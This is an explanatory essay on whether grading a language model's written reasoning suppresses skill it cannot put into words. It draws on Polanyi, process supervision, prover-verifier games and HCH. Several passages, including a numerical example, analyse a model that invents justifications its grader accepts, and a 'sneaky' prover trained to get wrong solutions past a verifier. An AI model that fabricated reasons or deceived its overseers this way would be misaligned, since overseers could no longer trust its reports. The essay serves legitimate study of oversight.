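# Whether supervising only verbalizable reasoning selects against tacit competence

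## Tacit skill, stated reasoning and what training rewards

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Some training methods grade this reasoning, alone or together with the answer, and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. If a model is good at something it cannot put into words, grading its written reasoning might weaken the skill, leave the skill intact while the model makes up an explanation for it, or teach the model to explain it.

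Suppose a chess model receives a position in standard text notation, analyses several candidate moves in writing and then names the move it will play, the format that *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses. The model already picks strong moves, but its grader is a weaker player who reads only the analysis and rewards the model when the analysis is convincing. The grader never learns whether the move was good. Strong human players would struggle under this rule too. Grandmasters typically calculate only a few moves ahead in the middle of a game, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, and they excel because they recognise patterns that they cannot fully express in symbols.

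Sometimes a model's stated reasoning obviously doesn't match the move it plays. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an example in which a chess model considers a king move to f2, discusses activating the rooks, and then plays b2 to b3, a move its analysis never mentions. A grader can catch that mismatch, but it is much harder to catch an analysis that argues fluently for the move played and yet had no part in choosing it.

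### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea of tacit skill its usual formulation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued in 2009), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million others and usually cannot say how. Polanyi's earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still cycle perfectly well. The wrong idea is more troubling for anyone who grades explanations, because this cyclist will readily give a false explanation in good faith.

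Polanyi explained this by arguing that a performer relies on the parts of a skill while attending to the whole. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Polanyi held that attending to the parts impairs a performance, and that attending to them completely would paralyse it. But he thought the parts could be discovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and taking a whole apart can deepen a person's understanding of it, provided they then put it back together.

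Tacit competence is the ability to answer or act correctly without being able to state the reasons. The word "competence" avoids a dispute about whether machines know anything, since a chess model can make good moves whether or not it has knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that machines and animals lack knowledge because they do not share human social life.

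Success does not always show skill. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists who were building a new type of laser, some of whom copied a short electrical lead from working designs without realising that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that these scientists seem to have known nothing about the lead, even tacitly, and got its length right only as a by-product of copying. By the same standard, a model that replays a memorised game shows less competence than one that finds good moves in new positions.

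Skills go unstated for different reasons, the mildest being that nobody has yet made the effort to describe them. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls such knowledge relational. People could describe it if they tried, but they are keeping it secret, or an expert does not realise what a learner needs to hear. Once someone notices that the length of the lead matters, they can say so in one sentence. A chess model might favour a pawn formation that no textbook names but that a coach could describe in a line.

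Other skills can be stated in full, but only at a length nobody could read. If a model rated a position by adding up two hundred thousand faint patterns, none of them decisive, an account short enough to read would leave out most of what determined the move. A rule can also be short enough to read but too slow for a person to apply. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer, at speed *v* and angle of imbalance *α*, into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's comment that no human can ride by the formula, although a robot with faster reactions might.

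The hardest case is a skill for which the overseer has no concepts. A true account of the skill may exist, and may even be brief, but the overseer wouldn't recognise what its terms refer to. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) comes close to describing this case. Cheng distinguishes knowledge that is too much to write down from knowledge that is impossible to write down. The second kind is impossible to write down because human language works with discrete categories, while the quantities inside a model vary continuously and all affect one another. People see at once that a watermelon is shaped more like a cantaloupe than a banana, though no geometrical term fits its shape exactly.

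Cheng also makes a bolder claim, that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that rules describing a model completely would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written IF-THEN program that engineers built in the 1980s, and that no such rules can exist because expert systems are weaker than language models. This does not follow, because a vastly larger set of rules need not share the limits of those that engineers extracted from interviews with experts, and a computer running a language model is itself carrying out a finite list of exact instructions. The argument does support a weaker claim, that a full account may be too long, or its terms too foreign, for a person to use. The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can also move. Collins sees no puzzle in knowledge that is tacit at one moment and explicit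 at another. He says only that nobody can explicate even the kind he considers most resistant, which depends on the shared life of a group, "as far as we can foresee".

From outside, it is hard to tell which case one is looking at. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, met the problem when they set out to measure how much of human taste people can put into words. They treat preferences among texts, such as which papers win prizes, as a sum:

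*preference = what a program can check + what a written rubric can capture + a shared remainder + noise and personal preference*

Some of the remainder could come from criteria that nobody has thought of yet, so Spangher and colleagues estimate how much those criteria would contribute. They still call the result a gap rather than tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out rival explanations. They study the taste of human judges, not a model's own skill, but the same caution applies to a chess model that fails to explain its moves.

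### How training acts on written reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the trace can serve as working memory.

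Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through written tokens. When a hard problem requires a long enough chain of dependent steps, the model must therefore carry that chain through its written reasoning. Choosing a decent chess move may not require such a chain, in which case the model can choose the move without writing out any reasoning.

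In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-reward outputs more likely. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used one version in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The model generates 96 solutions to a school mathematics problem, the researchers keep those with the right final answer, and the model trains to imitate them before the cycle repeats. This procedure doesn't check how a solution reached its answer, so if one got there through a faulty step, the model learns to imitate that step too.

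Training increases the average of a reward *R*(*x*, *z*, *a*), where *x* is the problem, *z* is the trace and *a* is the answer. Methods differ in which of these the reward depends on. Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the final answer or result, not on *z*. In chess, this feedback could be a strong program's rating of the move, or who won. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps of the stated reasoning.

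In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, the labelers stopped at the first negative step. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used them to train a process reward model, a second model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. It multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution, so a solution whose three steps get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41.

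An outcome reward is reliable if the answer checker is, according to *VeriGate* (2026), but it gives no direct information about which steps helped. A process reward model gives more detailed guidance, but it is itself learned and can be biased, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors.

The term "process supervision" also covers arrangements that differ in whether graders have help judging if the solution is right, which matters a good deal for tacit competence. Uesato and colleagues count the final answer as the last step of the trace, and they showed their annotators a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators the correct final answer. The chess grader who reads only the analysis has no such help, and the reward depends on *z* alone. A combined reward, which counts both a good move and a good analysis, is a third arrangement. Evidence about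 one of these arrangements need not hold for the others.

### Why overseers want the reasoning at all

Overseers might not need explanations if they could always check results, but often a result arrives years later or is as hard to judge as the original question. A bad method can also produce a good result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where software can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers but misses those that reach the right answer through wrong steps, which mislead the student. They add that understandable reasoning may one day help people notice when a system gets attractive results by deception. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the demand for explanations to societies' demand that courts support their decisions with clear written opinions.

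Lightman and colleagues also favour grading the steps because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using results as a stand-in for good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues are more cautious because they want to monitor traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A model rewarded only for its answers gains nothing directly from keeping such a plan out of the trace, whereas grading the trace might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. They also allow that grading traces could lead models to reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and they don't settle whether these benefits outweigh the risk.

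### Legibility, checkability and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a human or a weaker model can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, counting even confused or mistaken reasoning as legible if a person can follow it. It separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. Tacit competence would tend to show up as low coverage, in a trace that is clearly written and arrives at a good move but leaves out the reason for it.

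Checkability is the formal counterpart of legibility. Kirchner and colleagues define it for a prover, the model that produces a solution with its reasoning, and a verifier, the usually weaker model that judges it. Let *π*(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*, let *c* be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and let *v* be 1 when the verifier accepts and 0 when it rejects. Two conditions must hold:

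- Completeness: for every *x*, *c*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts.
- Soundness: for every *x* and every prover *π′* of the same model family, if *c*(*x*, *π′*(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, *π′*(*x*)) = 0. No such prover can get a wrong solution past the verifier.

Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so experimenters settle for high acceptance of correct solutions and few successful deceptions. Training a model to be checkable as well as correct may also make it less accurate than training it for correctness alone. This loss is called the legibility tax, and Kirchner and colleagues found one in school mathematics.

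Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning may include an invented justification, which supports the answer but played no part in producing it.

A chess position with a forced checkmate shows how reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose first that the model finds the mate by writing out thousands of variations in compact notation. A program can replay them and reject any faulty set, and the written search did produce the move. The reasoning lacks only legibility, because no person could follow it.

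Now suppose the model's trace is three plain sentences giving the line it relied on. A club player follows them easily and would notice a slip. But the same player also accepts an argument from a second model of the same family that omits the opponent's one good reply. The first model's trace is still legible and faithful, but checkability has failed, because soundness requires that no model in the family can get the player to accept a bad argument.

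A model playing chess may recognise a mating pattern before it writes anything, then write out a clear and correct line of play that a sound verifier accepts. The line proves that the move is good, but the model invented it to justify a move it had already found. The proof is enough for someone deciding whether to play the move, but someone predicting what the model will do in the next position needs to know how it actually chose this one.

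### What can become of the skill

Rewarding the model that plays well for its explanations may lead it to prefer moves that are easy to explain, such as captures, over quiet moves that it cannot defend in words, and so to play worse. This loss of skill need not be permanent. If the model still finds the strong move when asked for the move alone, training has suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

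Alternatively, the model may keep choosing moves as it did before and learn only which explanations the grader accepts. It would then be like Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride but has the wrong theory of balance. The grader would see the analyses improve but learn nothing from them about the play.

Overseers hope that the model will turn its skill into reasons they can check, so that the trace names the features that actually decide the move. This is most plausible for skill that nobody has yet put into words but could. If a full account would be impractically long, the model can at best shorten it, and if the overseer has no concepts for the skill, the overseer must learn some before any explanation helps.

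A decline in move quality suggests that the model has dropped or suppressed the skill, though a fair test needs a comparison model trained similarly but only for correctness. Steady quality is equally consistent with real and invented justifications. Telling them apart requires testing whether the stated reasons affect the move, for instance by altering the trace and checking whether the model then plays something else. The answer may vary within a single model, which could report its reasons accurately for captures and invent them for quiet moves.

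## The theoretical argument: what a reward on stated reasoning selects for

The case for expecting such rewards to harm tacit competence runs as follows:

1. Some competence is tacit.
2. The reward depends only on the stated reasoning.
3. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common at the expense of other behaviour.
4. So a model in such training either loses its tacit competence or disguises it with invented reasons.

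The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, makes a closely related argument about people. Experts often act on reasons that non-experts cannot grasp. Having to justify themselves to non-experts pressures them to give reasons that non-experts can understand, which distorts what they say and do. Nguyen builds on Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC lectures, which warned that demands for transparency encourage evasion and deception. For example, a doctor might act on trained instinct and then write down a reason that fits the official diagnostic criteria. The patient still benefits from the instinct in that case, but Nguyen also worries that experts will stop doing whatever they cannot justify on paper.

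### When tacit skill matters

Nguyen's examples of tacit skill include the paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby is unwell, from a mix of skin tone, movement and eye contact. Nguyen's argument requires only that some expertise be tacit, so it holds even though experts can explain much of what they do. It also applies to reasons that an expert can state in full but a lay reader cannot assess, such as a statistician's grounds for distrusting an analysis. A grader who can't follow sound reasoning may score it as low as no reasoning.

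Training can do harm only if the tacit skill also produces correct answers that stated reasoning would miss. If a chess model picks equally good moves with or without written analysis, rewarding the analysis doesn't weaken its play. The possible harm grows with the gap between the two, which will differ from task to task.

### What the reward depends on

Existing training methods often break the premise that the reward depends only on the stated reasoning. For example, Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues showed annotators the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for training models to write code, which adds a reward for good reasoning only when the final program is correct.

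The same work describes a way to score individual steps without human readers. A second model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. A step that no person would understand can score well, but only if the second model can build on it. If the step relies on an insight the first model left unstated and the second model lacks, the continuations will fail and the step will score low.

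*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* uses a reward that is a weighted combination of answer accuracy and reasoning quality. A program extracts separate claims from the trace and compares each with known facts. This exposes false claims, but a model could still earn reward for true claims that did not influence its answer.

The premise is most nearly true where nobody can judge the result. Nguyen contrasts judging doctors by the lives they save with examining their criteria for prescribing a drug. Judging by results leaves experts free to reach them however they think best, but it requires non-experts to recognise a good result. Members of the US Congress once accused the National Endowment for the Arts of mishandling funds because the plays it supported had sold poorly. They could read box-office returns, but it takes expertise to tell whether a play is groundbreaking. Limiting an AI system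 to what its overseer can understand can also exclude good strategies. By its designers' own account, MONA, a training method that rewards actions whose value an overseer can foresee, gives up some good strategies that the overseer cannot understand.

### Selecting against a skill and failing to select for it

Training does not remove everything that it fails to reward. Suppose that a model behaves in several different ways, and that *p* is the share of its outputs that come from one of them. In a simplified picture of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies that share by the behaviour's reward relative to the average:

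*p*(new) = *p* × *R* / *R̄*

Here *R* is the average reward for that behaviour and *R̄* is the average over all the model's outputs. Training selects against a behaviour that earns less than *R̄*, making it rarer. If a skill makes no difference to the reward, training selects neither for nor against it. The skill may last a long time, or updates meant for something else may overwrite it.

A chess model that plays by instinct and writes nothing will lose reward if its grader requires explanations, so training selects against it. But it loses reward because it writes nothing, and a model that plays the same moves by instinct and also writes an acceptable analysis may lose none.

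Rewarding explanations can even select for instinct. Someone who gets credit only for finished proofs still benefits from good hunches about which proof to attempt, even if the hunches don't appear in the proof. Similarly, a chess player with good instincts picks better lines to analyse. But good instincts raise the reward only if good answers are easier to defend than bad ones. If the grader accepts a fluent analysis of any reasonable-looking move, a player with poor instincts scores just as well.

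Another limit on the reward is that training can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces occasionally. Invented reasons probably appear early, because language models have learned from many plausible explanations. A sound account of the model's own instinct may never appear, in which case rewarding it won't help.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

How these pressures balance depends on how much weight the reward gives to right answers. The numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism, and no experiment produced them. Let the reward be

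*R* = *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × approval

where accuracy is the share of correct answers, approval is the grader's average score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight on accuracy. At *w* = 0 the reward depends on the reasoning alone. Four models compete:

- The explicit reasoner uses only reasons it can state. Its accuracy is 0.70 and its approval 0.95.
- The silent model answers by tacit skill and explains almost nothing. Its accuracy is 0.85 and its approval 0.10.
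- The inventor answers by the same skill and makes up reasons. Its accuracy is 0.85 and its approval 0.90 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that the grader detects the invention and gives it zero.
- The translator finds sound reasons for a share *t* of the extra correct answers that tacit skill provides, and otherwise answers as the explicit reasoner does. Its accuracy is 0.70 + 0.15*t* and its approval 0.95.

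| Model | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reasoner | 0.950 | 0.825 | 0.725 |
| Silent model | 0.100 | 0.475 | 0.775 |
| Inventor, never caught (*d* = 0) | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| Inventor, caught one time in five (*d* = 0.2) | 0.720 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| Translator of half the skill (*t* = 0.5) | 0.950 | 0.863 | 0.793 |

The silent model scores 0.15 higher than the explicit reasoner on accuracy and 0.85 lower on approval. It gets the higher reward only if 0.15*w* is greater than 0.85(1 − *w*), which requires *w* to exceed 0.85. At equal weights, if the explicit reasoner were the only alternative, the silent model would fall from half of all outputs to about 0.4% within ten rounds under the simplified rule above.

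The inventor loses much less approval. Its approval is 0.05 + 0.90*d* below the explicit reasoner's, so at *w* = 0.5 it earns a higher reward when that gap is smaller than its 0.15 advantage in accuracy. This holds when *d* is below about 0.11, meaning the grader catches fewer than about one invention in nine. At *w* = 0.75 the limit rises to about 0.44, because more weight on accuracy protects the tacit skill whether or not the model is honest about it. Below *w* = 0.25 the inventor earns less than the explicit reasoner even if the grader never catches it.

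The inventor's accuracy exceeds the translator's by 0.15(1 − *t*). At *w* = 0.5 and with no detection, this advantage outweighs the translator's extra 0.05 in approval until *t* reaches two thirds. Beyond that point, the translator earns more reward at any value of *d*. If the grader catches one invention in twenty, the translator needs to translate only about 37% of the extra answers to earn more than the inventor.

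At *w* = 0 the translator and the explicit reasoner both earn 0.95. The translator gives more correct answers, but they earn it no extra reward, so nothing in training preserves the skill. Training would favour the skill only if it also led to reasoning that the grader scored higher, as good hunches lead to better proofs.

The effect of better detection therefore depends heavily on *t*. Suppose the inventor dominates at *w* = 0.5 and the overseer then raises *d* from zero to 0.2. If the model can translate some of its skill, the translator takes over and some of the extra accuracy survives. If it can't translate any, the explicit reasoner takes over, which removes the skill along with the false explanations, and accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.70.

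Nguyen expects the same of people. Experts can invent reasons while oversight is lax, but once overseers can check those reasons independently, experts must limit themselves to actions they can actually justify. They can still use some of their skill within that limit. The arts endowment could consider only plays with decent box-office prospects and then choose the best of those by its own judgment, much as a chess model could use tacit skill to choose among the moves it can defend. The greater loss comes when experts adopt the public criteria as their own and pick plays for their earnings. In Nguyen's account, this often happens gradually. Law-school administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to treat the rankings as their main goal.

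Posterior GRPO rewards approved reasoning only when the answer is correct. To model this, suppose that the second term of the reward becomes (1 − *w*) × accuracy × approval, and that the grader approves of reasoning equally often for right and wrong answers. The translator now earns more than the explicit reasoner even at *w* = 0, because each extra correct answer is another chance to earn approval. The inventor benefits in the same way, and at *w* = 0.5 it earns more than the explicit reasoner until *d* reaches about 0.33, three times the earlier limit.

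All these thresholds depend on the assumed accuracy gap of 0.15. With the original reward at *w* = 0.5, a tacit skill that added only 0.04 would not make invention worthwhile even if the grader never caught it. The example also holds the models' abilities fixed, whereas a real model could get better at inventing, translating or both during training.

### Could words capture Ramanujan's skill?

The example takes *t* as given. AI researchers in effect disputed how large *t* could be for an exceptional mathematician when they debated HCH (a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH"). In this thought experiment, a person answers questions with unlimited help from copies of the same process.

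Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with a worker who has 15 minutes for a task and can hand sub-questions to other workers, who can do the same. HCH is the limiting case, with no cap on the number of workers. To compute 351 × 5019, the first worker might ask a second for 300 × 5019 and a third for 50 × 5019, then add the results to 5019 to get 1,761,669. In the basic version, workers share only what they explicitly pass to one another. Other workers can't use a worker's hunch unless that worker can put it into a message, so HCH is an idealised form of reasoning that can be put into words.

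The AI researcher Paul Christiano asks in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) whether a process like this could know everything that another computation knows. Christiano's definition treats a set of beliefs as a list of estimates, one for every quantity *X*. Let 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂ be two such sets, and let 𝔼 be our own. Then 𝔼₁ dominates 𝔼₂, from our point of view, if for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets,

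𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[*X*] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

One set of beliefs dominates another if we keep trusting the first whatever we learn about the second. If we find out that the two disagree about *X*, we side with the first. A question-answering system is "ascription universal" if its stated answers dominate all the beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to any computation slightly less powerful than itself.

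These ascribed beliefs include some that are never stated in the computation. For example, one could infer how much a chess program must value a pawn from the move it makes in a given position, assuming that it is trying to win. An ascription-universal overseer would have to know at least as much as the program about the value of a pawn. In the example of the tacit skill, the overseer could explain every correct answer that the skill produces.

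Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) tests the idea on Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results. If HCH is ascription universal, it should dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu sees no reason why breaking reasoning down into words should reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, and notes that no later mathematician seems to have shared his style. Zhu concedes that explicit reasoning is enough to verify the results, since later mathematicians have confirmed most of them, and that universality may not require reproducing the intuitions.

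Zhu's main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a nested fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew as soon as he heard the puzzle that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

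A commenter replied that such stories exaggerate the mystery, because an experienced mathematician could see how to solve the problem within a minute. The condition on the houses simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Substituting *u* = 2*n* + 1 and *v* = 2*x* gives *u*² − 2*v*² = 1, a Pell equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Its solutions include (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70) and (577, 408), and the fractions *u*/*v* approach the square root of 2. Only the last pair puts *n* in the required range, with 288 houses and *x* = 204.

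The commenter raised a similar doubt about the best-known Ramanujan story, which comes from G. H. Hardy's obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had a dull number, 1729, and Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways. According to Bruce Berndt, who has proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, Ramanujan had written this fact down years before. Hardy too doubted that Ramanujan had any special secret, and believed that all mathematicians think in fundamentally similar ways.

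This reply weakens the case that some thinking can't be put into words, but it doesn't settle how much of Ramanujan's skill an explanation could pass on. The derivation shows how someone could have reached the answer, which is not evidence that Ramanujan reached it that way. Reading it also doesn't give a beginner the practice that makes Pell's equation come to mind.

Commenting on Zhu's post, the researcher Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed and then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. Christiano had hoped that the overseer would need only a constant multiple of the computation it oversees. Wei Dai thought that the computation needed could easily grow faster than in proportion to the theorem-prover's own, perhaps faster than any polynomial. The overseers might first need new theory, for instance about how to assign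 sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. If so, a full translation might exist in principle but require too much computation, and *t* would stay low in practice.

Christiano concedes part of this, accepting that an understandable argument for a strategy may be much larger than the strategy, and that some strategies that work may have no clean argument in their favour. He therefore wants an overseer to be able to trust a method because of its record of success. Learning that a method predicts well is fairly easy, but working out what else it implies about the world, and whether to believe those implications, is much harder.

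### Checking a result and finding one

When Hardy asked for proofs, Ramanujan replied in a letter of February 1913 that Hardy should verify the results instead and, if they held up, grant that there might be some truth in the methods. Ramanujan had reason to think that an honest account of his methods would count against him. He told Hardy that in his theory the series 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … sums to −1/12, and predicted that Hardy would direct him to "the lunatic asylum". Mathematicians can now give that equation a rigorous meaning, but a grader who scored only the explanation might well have rejected it in 1913.

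But Hardy found that Ramanujan's work on the distribution of prime numbers rested on invalid proofs and that many of the results were false. Ramanujan's success with other formulas had given no indication of this. Anyone who trusts a tacit skill because of its track record has the same problem when its results are hard to check.

Ramanujan was, in Hardy's words, "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of how he reached his results. When he came to Cambridge in 1914, Hardy hesitated to teach him modern standards of proof, for fear of breaking "the spell of his inspiration", but did so anyway. Within a few years Ramanujan could tell whether he had proved a theorem, and Hardy saw no decline in his flow of original ideas. This is one man's recollection of one pupil. Ramanujan also still got full credit for his discoveries, so his case resembles a reward that counts both results and reasoning,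 and we can't tell from it what would have happened if only the proofs had counted.

A recent case from AI shows how different checking a result can be from finding it. In July 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse.

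The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, shows that the new map is easy to check. A short calculation gives a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere. The map also sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it can't have an inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced.

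Finding the map was harder than verifying it. Tao notes that a determinant of this kind could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the right degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians later explained the example in geometric terms, but the calculation that proves it correct doesn't show how to find another.

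A reward for stated reasoning could still have strengthened the skill used to find this map. The model would have earned full approval just by writing out the calculation, which is short, sound and convincing, without explaining how it found the map. The same holds for any tacit skill whose results have short proofs. A quiet chess move seldom has a short proof, since its benefits may appear only twenty moves later, so the reward depends on what the model can make the grader believe.

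## Training experiments with prover-verifier games

One way to make a grader harder to fool is to train it alongside the model, so that it learns which explanations to reject. Researchers call this a prover-verifier game. It adapts an older idea from theoretical computer science, in which a weak but honest party checks the claims of a strong party it does not trust.

### Proof by conversation

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A prover with great computing power exchanges messages about a claim with a much weaker verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim. The completeness error *ε*₁ is the largest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, and the soundness error *ε*₂ is the largest chance that it accepts a false claim from any prover. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, count a system as valid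 if *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ is less than 1, which is the sum for a verifier that decides by tossing a coin.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested small neural networks on the problem of whether two graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them, are the same apart from the names of their points. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. A prover that keeps giving good matches has probably found a real correspondence. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly, but those that had to decide after a single message from the prover did not improve.

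The prover in this puzzle demonstrates its competence without explaining it. In a zero-knowledge proof, a kind of interactive proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true. So a system can be checkable even if it never puts its skill into words. A chess model could likewise convince a club player by answering every defence the player tries. But in the games researchers have used to make language models' solutions legible, the prover sends one written solution and the verifier scores it, so the text must contain everything needed to convince the verifier.

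### Why the verifier should move first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned the single-message version into a game between two neural networks. The verifier receives reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover receives reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. The two networks therefore have the same goal when the correct answer is "yes" and opposite goals when it is "no".

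What the prover and verifier learn depends on which commits to a strategy first and on when they see the problem. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player chooses its strategy first, knowing that the other will then choose its own best response. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orderings. Complete and sound protocols are equilibria in only three of them, and every equilibrium is such a protocol in only two. In both of these orderings, the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem.

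If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. The prover's loss on each problem is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If "yes" is right half the time, a prover that always sends the same message leaves the verifier at 50% and has a loss of about 0.69 per problem. If its messages instead moved the verifier to 90% on half the problems and 10% on the other half, its average loss would be 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this outcome "flood the zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

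If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can choose to give that problem's right answer, which teaches it nothing about checking claims. If both players choose at the same time, before seeing the problem, they may get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages. The prover then gains nothing by sending good messages, and while the messages are useless, the verifier gains nothing by reading them.

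A verifier that chooses its rule first avoids these traps. The prover will exploit any weakness in the rule, so the verifier's best choice is a rule that no prover can exploit. Once that rule is fixed, the prover can win only by sending good proofs of true claims. A chess grader could follow the same principle by announcing in advance that it will accept a claim of forced mate only if the analysis includes a reply to every legal defence.

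Anil and colleagues tried the game on small images of red and blue squares, each containing one plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour of the plus but could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. The verifier was right every time it answered "yes", and 99% of the time when they optimised the messages directly instead. A verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover was never right when it answered "yes" under either attack. Similarly, a grader that has seen only honest explanations may be easily fooled by invented ones.

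### A guarantee and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes-or-no questions to mathematics problems with many possible answers. Their prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. Their theorem covers any reward under which a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that does not, and a higher verifier score earns more among solutions that fit the role.

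Under these conditions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the verifier and the two provers are in an equilibrium that the verifier leads. The proof works by contradiction. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by submitting a correct solution. If some wrong solution had a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by submitting it. In either case, the players would not be in equilibrium.

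Both steps require a prover that can produce any solution to any problem. Kirchner and colleagues assume this by letting the provers be any function from problems to solutions, and they acknowledge that real language models cover only a small part of that range. The assumption removes the difficulty posed by tacit competence, because a prover that can write any text can always write the convincing proof, even if a real model with the same skill could not find one.

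The theorem also doesn't require the verifier to be weak. A verifier that can solve every problem could satisfy both conditions by comparing final answers and ignoring the reasoning. The prover is under pressure to write legibly only when the verifier can't solve the problems without help, so experimenters have to choose a small enough model as the verifier.

Hammond and Adam-Day found further limits in the single-message game of Anil and colleagues. Its guarantee requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim, which confines the game to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A verifier that can ask questions and is allowed to make some mistakes can handle PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger and that includes finding the winner in many board games.

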